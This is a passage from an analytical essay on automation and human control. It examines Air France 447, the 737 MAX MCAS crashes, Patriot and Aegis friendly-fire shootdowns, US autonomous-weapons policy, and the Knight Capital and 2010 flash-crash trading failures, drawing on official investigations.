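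He may also have thought he was flying too fast. The noise and shaking of a stall can suggest high speed, and at one point he said, "I have the impression we have speed." Pilots also commonly believed that this kind of aircraft could not stall, which is nearly true in normal law but false in alternate law. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot usually has to pull back more and more to hold height as the speed drops. The A330 in alternate law did not require this, so he lacked that cue.

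The pilots died, so all of this is inference about what they were thinking. The recordings show what they did and said and what the instruments on the left side displayed, but not which false belief mattered most.

### Missing training and lost skill

The investigators' evidence on Air France 447 points more to skills the pilots never had the chance to learn than to skills they had lost. People still often cite the accident as a case of skill loss, in line with Bainbridge's argument about automation and practice.

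Since basic training, the two copilots had practised stalls in only one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, when they first qualified on the A320. In those sessions they knew the warning was coming and had prepared the response. At cruising height the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller, and BEA describes practice in flying by hand at high altitude as non-existent. Both men had done all their airline flying on fly-by-wire Airbus aircraft, and they had never acquired this skill, rather than acquiring it and then losing it.

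Startle adds to the problem because a sudden, unexpected event disrupts thinking for a while, and a scheduled exercise does not reproduce that disruption. The investigators concluded that the training had not prepared the crew for the effect of surprise on either pilot or on their ability to work together.

Skill loss may still have played a part. Both copilots had learned in their first hours of flying to lower the nose in a stall, and the younger one held a glider licence. The safety case for the aircraft assumed that pilots would retain this knowledge for decades while almost never using it. The captain had flown older jets, including the Caravelle and an early Boeing 737, so he had more skill to lose, but he entered the cockpit when the aircraft was already deep in the stall. Nobody had tracked the three men's hand flying over the years, so we cannot tell whether it had declined.

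Stephen Casner and colleagues ran a more direct test in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, and graded their performance. They also interrupted the pilots to ask what they were thinking about.

The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan the instruments and fly by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

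This fits Air France 447 fairly well, since the crew's most damaging mistake was misunderstanding what the aircraft was doing. It also suggests that an hour of hand flying each month may preserve the wrong skill. But the sample is small, and the pilots knew researchers were watching them. The experiment measured each pilot once, so it shows what pilots could do after years of automated flying but not how good they had been before. The link with wandering thoughts is a correlation, and weaker pilots may just pay less attention.

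### How MCAS moved the tail

The automation on Air France 447 shut off, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a program that most pilots had never heard of kept acting on a false sensor reading while the crews tried to counteract it.

The 737 was designed in the 1960s, and for the MAX version Boeing fitted larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than before. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column too light as the nose came up. Regulators require the pull to get heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

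MCAS worked in a short loop:

1. It became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. If the angle-of-attack reading was too high, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees per second.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again if the reading was still high.

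The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them per flight, so a single faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly. An early version activated only if it also detected unusually high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, it removed the acceleration requirement and raised the limit. Each change made sense for the handling problem the engineers were solving, but together they made a sensor failure much more dangerous.

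### Four seconds and ten

When Boeing assessed the risk of an unwanted activation, it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within four seconds, as federal guidance allowed. An investigation published by the US House transportation committee in September 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing kept this result from the regulator.

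The difference matters a good deal because MCAS in service moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate the stabiliser travels about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in about 9.3 seconds. A pilot who needs ten seconds to respond faces the whole movement, and if he only pauses it, he faces another soon afterwards.

One test pilot's slow response was a reason to run more tests under realistic conditions, though it was too little evidence to estimate how pilots in general would respond. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reported that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser's movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In both accidents the crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and height readings.

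Pilots also lacked a description of MCAS. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know that MCAS now operated at low speeds. Boeing had a commercial motive, because airlines wanted to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator sessions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such sessions proved necessary. Pilots instead took a short course on a computer or tablet.

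### Two crashes in five months

Before a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. During the flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot travelling with them in the cockpit, eventually used two cutout switches to turn off the motor that drives the stabiliser. They landed safely, but their written report left out much of what had happened, so the mechanics did not find the cause.

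The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with his trim switches. He then gave control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the nose dropped further with each cycle. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. In December 2018 the FAA estimated internally that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the design was not corrected. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In the meantime, the FAA relied on pilots to contain the fault, although the first accident had given reason to doubt that they could.

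On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. The crew used the cutout switches, but the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew restored electrical power to the stabiliser, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

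These pilots noticed that something was wrong and tried to override the automation, so the case shows a risk other than the usual worry, complacency. Their overrides failed because they didn't know what they were overriding, and because the fallback, a hand-turned wheel, did not work well in the conditions where they needed it.

### Dividing the responsibility, and changing the aircraft

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air accident, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manual, the miscalibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. The House committee concentrated on Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing had rushed to compete with Airbus and withheld information, and that the FAA had delegated so much of the certification work to Boeing employees that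 it no longer understood the aircraft properly.

Some American politicians and commentators blamed the foreign crews, and in April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that pilots had not completely followed the procedures in some cases. This came close to making the dead pilots a moral crumple zone. But the crews did make mistakes. The NTSB and the BEA both objected that Ethiopian investigators had given too little attention to the pilots' actions in their final report, published in 2022. For example, the Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power, which made the manual wheel much harder to turn.

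How much weight to give these errors depends on what a manufacturer can reasonably expect of a pilot. If a design is safe only when an average crew diagnoses an undocumented fault within seconds, amid several false alarms, it seems better to correct the design than to rely on training. A manufacturer can change every aircraft it has sold, but it may be impossible to train thousands of pilots to respond perfectly to a rare surprise.

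Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to return on 18 November 2020, and the European regulator followed in January 2021. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to make these changes:

| Before the crashes | After the changes |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree |
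| It could activate repeatedly | It activates once for each high angle-of-attack event |
| Repeated activations could overpower the crew | The pilot can always counter it with the control column |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most aircraft | The alert works on all aircraft |
| Pilots took a short computer course | Pilots train in a simulator and learn how MCAS works |

Boeing had meant the faulty alert to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional extra display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in a routine update about three years later. The alert did not work on either of the aircraft that crashed. A working alert might not have prevented the crashes, but it could have helped the Lion Air mechanics find the fault.

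### Legal responsibility in 2026

The investigating judges dismissed the Air France 447 case in 2019. A higher court reversed that decision in 2021 and sent Airbus and Air France to trial. The trial court acquitted both in April 2023. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), that court found negligence and recognised the companies' civil liability, but held that nobody had shown with certainty that the negligence caused the crash.

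The Paris Court of Appeal took the opposite view on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, which is the maximum but a symbolic sum for companies of this size (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The court attributed four faults to Airbus and two to Air France, which it set out in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). It found that Airbus:

- did not provide a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure, although there had already been incidents involving three Pitot probes;
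- had not introduced a new stall-recovery procedure before the accident;
- underestimated the seriousness of the probe failures; and
- was slow to inform airlines about them.

It found that Air France had not given its crews suitable training for the situation and had made too little use of reports from its pilots, who had run into the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009.

The third fault was that Airbus kept the probe failure in the category "major". In the court's view, classifying it as "dangerous" would have allowed regulators to order corrective action and ground the aircraft. The fault resembles Boeing's misjudgement of MCAS, because both manufacturers rated a failure as manageable on the assumption that pilots would handle it.

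The two French courts disagreed mainly about causation. A defender of the acquittal can point out that the pilots, not the companies, pulled the stick back, and that nobody can prove what a better-trained crew would have done. The appeal court reasoned that the companies' faults had started a chain of events that included the pilots' actions. It described each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the situation that made the deaths possible. It also cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, so a crew who knew the right procedure could have saved it.

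That reasoning is persuasive about the companies' share of the responsibility. But the court went further and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. BEA had included the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall in the chain of events. Its report expressly avoids assigning blame, so it does not strictly contradict the court. But preventing another crash requires an account that includes the pilots' errors, whether or not the pilots should be punished.

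The convictions may be overturned. Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued the same day, that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts. Airbus noted that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutors' position and the earlier decisions. Air France also said it would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

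The American case against Boeing ended without a conviction. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only individual to stand trial, was acquitted in March 2022.

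In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the terms of the plea. In May 2025 the department decided not to prosecute, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He wrote that he did not think the deal served the public interest, but that the law gave him no power to make the government prosecute.

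## Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war

Patriot is an air defence system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers, and a control station where a small crew follows objects on screens. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged every Iraqi ballistic missile that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews saw what looked like a hostile missile, and their training gave them little reason to doubt it, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 and the 737 MAX could at least tell that something had gone wrong.

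### What the computer does and what the crew does

The radar picks up an object and the computer tracks it. The computer can label the track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies. It then picks out and ranks the threatening tracks. The crew can identify tracks by hand instead, and should add information the software lacks, such as the route that allied aircraft are taking home.

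Kahn and colleagues explain that the Patriot's operating mode determines whether a person or the computer decides to fire. In semi-automatic mode, a person must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any target that meets set criteria unless somebody stops it.

The Army psychologist John Hawley, in *Patriot Wars* (2017), describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, giving the crew few chances to influence the computer's choices. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft.

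### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired on the aircraft, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

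The British board of inquiry found that the criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Two forms of IFF could have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery's equipment for the encrypted form was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a broken IFF. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

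The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this isolation might explain the missing codes, and that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

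American officials blamed the misidentification on a fault in the Tornado's IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board counted that fault as one of several causes. That seems fairer because a safe procedure has to allow for a broken IFF transmitter.

Accounts differ on which mode the Patriot battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, says that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while the British summary says that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. If the Tornado was one of these, requiring human approval did not prevent the shootdown.

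### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned the launchers to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the official findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported a jet as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre agreed. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading towards it. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The missiles killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

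Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track and the officer directing the battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

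These accounts conflict on whether anybody meant to fire. In its favour, Hawley's account explains how operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile, which the official summary did not. But he was writing 14 years later, and the full report of the main Pentagon review is classified. If he is right, the extra safeguard contributed to the second accident, because the order now had a different effect on the computer than the officer intended. The Airbus crew near Strasbourg had made a similar mistake about a mode.

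Agreement between the batteries was poor evidence because two crews with the same training and similar equipment can easily make the same error.

A spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation was based on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

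### Two engagements out of eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, two of which (18%) hit the wrong side. Breaking Defense also gives a total of 11, but it counts launches, and a battery can fire more than one missile in an engagement. The Board also mentions a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.

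The 18% figure depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. With 90 enemy missiles and the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. If *f* is the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft on any one flight, the expected friendly share of engagements is about

41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9).

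For that share to drop to 1% in the same war, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000. A classifier that is right nearly every time can still do badly when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and it identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- The encrypted IFF performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown this many times, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
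- Air defence systems did not share information well enough, so a battery could be very much alone on the battlefield.
- Patriot's largely automatic procedures, its displays and its software suited a heavy missile attack, which was a poor match for the war it was actually in.

### How the Army came to trust the system

Patriot entered service in 1984, 19 years before the Iraq war, but its automatic mode was not used in combat until the 1991 Gulf War. Studies of the system that Hawley worked on before 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because the software handled ambiguous situations poorly. In its early guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

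Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so in 1991 Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. The number of hits is disputed, but the Army came home proud of the system. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, caused by the kind of misclassification that later proved fatal. By 2002, Army guidance treated automatic engagement as the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

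In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence, and he urged the designers of the system and its training to be cautious. The Army instead used less experienced crews and gave them less training, and it did not change its approach when later operational tests produced more incidents of the same kind. Instructors drilled fixed procedures, so crews qualified without much practice in judging doubtful cases. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but that their training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms.

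In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Bainbridge had called this kind of monitoring impossible, and a Patriot crew may also have to make a lethal decision while doing it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

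Hawley had an interest in showing that his warnings were right, but the British board and the Defense Science Board, working separately, also criticised the way crews were trained to trust the system. He concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but bad at predicting how many and when. The Army could have learned from his paper in 1992 what to test for, but not how many aircraft it would lose.

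### What changed afterwards

After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed permission for each engagement, and ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Hawley thinks this put Patriot out of action. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the coalition.

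The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF and sharing information better between systems. The Army added checks to the chain of command for engagements and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Britain began modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure, and planned to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off.

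By 2017, Hawley still considered the training too short. Crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire.

### The Navy's Aegis system and Iran Air 655

The US Navy's Aegis system tracks and engages aircraft and missiles from warships and, like Patriot, can fire without a human order. Kahn and colleagues find that its automatic functions closely resemble Patriot's, but that the Navy organised its use around human judgement. Several sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Training material warns them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system may be faulty.

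On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

The airliner had taken off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Aegis recorded its movements correctly, but the crew misread its altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew told their captain that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. He ordered two missiles launched when it was nine miles away.

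The mistake then passed up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its usual corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation, which drew on the ship's recorded data, found that the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor.

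Automation bias cannot explain this error, because the crew acted against correct information from the machine. Fogarty partly blamed combat stress, and Kahn and colleagues agree that the crew's stress mattered. The design may also have contributed, since accurate data can still be hard to read in a few minutes of fighting. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary planned to change how critical information about approaching targets was displayed and to test operators psychologically. Nobody faced disciplinary action.

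The contrast between the two services is not clear-cut. Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism comes from a training manual published in 1991, three years after the shootdown. Under the same manual, crews had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply. The Patriot crew followed much the same rule when it fired on the Tornado. We also have no count of Aegis engagements to compare with Patriot's 11, so we cannot tell from these cases which approach was safer. They do show that a crew under pressure can kill the wrong people either by trusting a wrong classification or by overlooking a correct reading.

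### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at American ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jet for one of the missiles. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, and that missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

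The failures closely resembled those of 2003. The ship's IFF kept breaking down, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that these faults had persisted for weeks and that the strike group had done little about them. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the aircraft carrier whose jets it was protecting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough.

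The investigators held the captain responsible, and the Navy replaced him about a month later. They also recognised that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor understanding of events. The Navy found the same IFF software problem across its Aegis ships, which blaming the captain alone would not have fixed, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the system.

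The captain of the Gettysburg made the decision personally, in a service that prefers human judgement, and still mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. Human approval adds protection only when the person has information the computer lacks, or enough time to get it. The captain and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of either.

### American policy in 2026

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, dates from January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, so the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon also requires weapons to perform reliably under realistic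 conditions.

In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline was in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision.

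Congress may put parts of the existing policy into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require appropriate human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not specify what human judgement would involve. The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill that month.

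Hawley's experience gives some reason to doubt that a general requirement for human judgement will achieve much. Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control," but nobody clearly defined it, and he saw it have little effect on how the Army designed or used the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have claimed to meet it, since they were qualified and followed their rules of engagement. It would have been harder for them to pass a realistic test in which they faced a screen full of friendly aircraft, some with broken IFF, and were scored on how many they fired at.

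## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash

A Patriot crew could have about a minute to decide whether to fire, but an electronic share-trading program can place more than a thousand orders in a second, so nobody can review them one at a time. People set the rules in advance, and the program decides when, where and at what price to trade. The market is also tightly coupled, because each program reacts to prices that other programs have just changed.

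### An old function left on the servers

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until the customer had all the shares requested. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code to take part.

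The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated what went wrong that day. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Each order carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on, and Knight's programmers reused it for the new code. They planned to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would start the new function instead.

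When Knight still used Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code but didn't retest Power Peg.

Over several days from 27 July 2012, Knight copied the new code to the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. Although the rollout was staged, the stages probably tested very little, because the exchange's programme had not started and there were no live orders for the new code to handle.

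### Why the orders kept multiplying

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when early orders reached the router. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the fault worked as follows:

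1. A customer's order reached the router with the flag set to "yes".
2. On seven servers the flag started the new code, which handled the order correctly. On the eighth it started Power Peg.
3. Power Peg sent a child order to an exchange, where another trader accepted it.
4. The counter no longer stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete, so it kept sending child orders.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, an average of about 19,000 per order.

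Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible response to a software failure, but here the incoming orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg on those servers too once the new code was gone.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it didn't own the shares and would have to buy them back. Knight lost over $460 million on these positions. The orders also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

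### The limit that did not limit anything

Senior staff at Knight saw the unwanted shares building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Knight's monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

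An automatic $2 million limit on the account could have taken effect within seconds. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace the account would have passed the limit in under a second. The pace was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average it would have taken about eight seconds. A limit that low might also have blocked legitimate trades, since the account held positions from several sources. A $200 million limit would still have prevented most of the loss.

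Knight had a control on order prices, but it did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The control might not have helped anyway, because the error was in the number of orders.

Knight's managers had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking more broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders.

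The SEC rightly said that a simple double-check of the servers could have averted the disaster, but the next fault might have been somewhere else. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure seems more valuable because it works whatever the cause. The SEC charged Knight, not the technician, so this case did not produce a moral crumple zone. A group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, another trading firm, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

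### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's router malfunctioned, but a market can also fail when the main program follows its user's instructions. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of it within the next fifteen minutes.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official account that September. Traders were already nervous, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

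The program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule makes some sense because high volume usually means there are many buyers, but volume also rises when short-term traders pass the same contracts among themselves, and the program's own sales add to it.

A simplified model shows how this feedback works. Let *B* be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the program, and let *k* be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands in that minute, counting the first sale. Volume then settles at

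*B* / (1 − 0.09*k*).

Volume settles at about 1.22 times *B* if *k* is 2, and at about 3.6 times *B* if *k* is 8. If *k* is above about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts or something stops it.

Nobody has measured *k* for that afternoon, but the program did sell quickly. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a study of trading records, gives an average volume of about 2.4 million contracts a day for the three days before the crash, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that volume, the program would have needed over two hours to finish. It actually sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, five times as fast. Some of the extra volume came from general anxiety in the market rather than from the feedback.

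The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell constantly and hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the program was trying to sell. Shortly before the low point, they sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further. Other traders bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

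By 2:45:28, offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders. Trading reopened with an auction, as it does every morning, and prices began to recover.

The pause covered only the futures, and some shares kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Many came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a price dropped to a certain level.

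### The dispute over the cause

According to the official report, the sell program triggered the crash, and a shortage of buyers made the damage so severe. Nanex, a market data company, objected that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. Menkveld and Yueshen had the seller's own data, so their finding deserves more weight.

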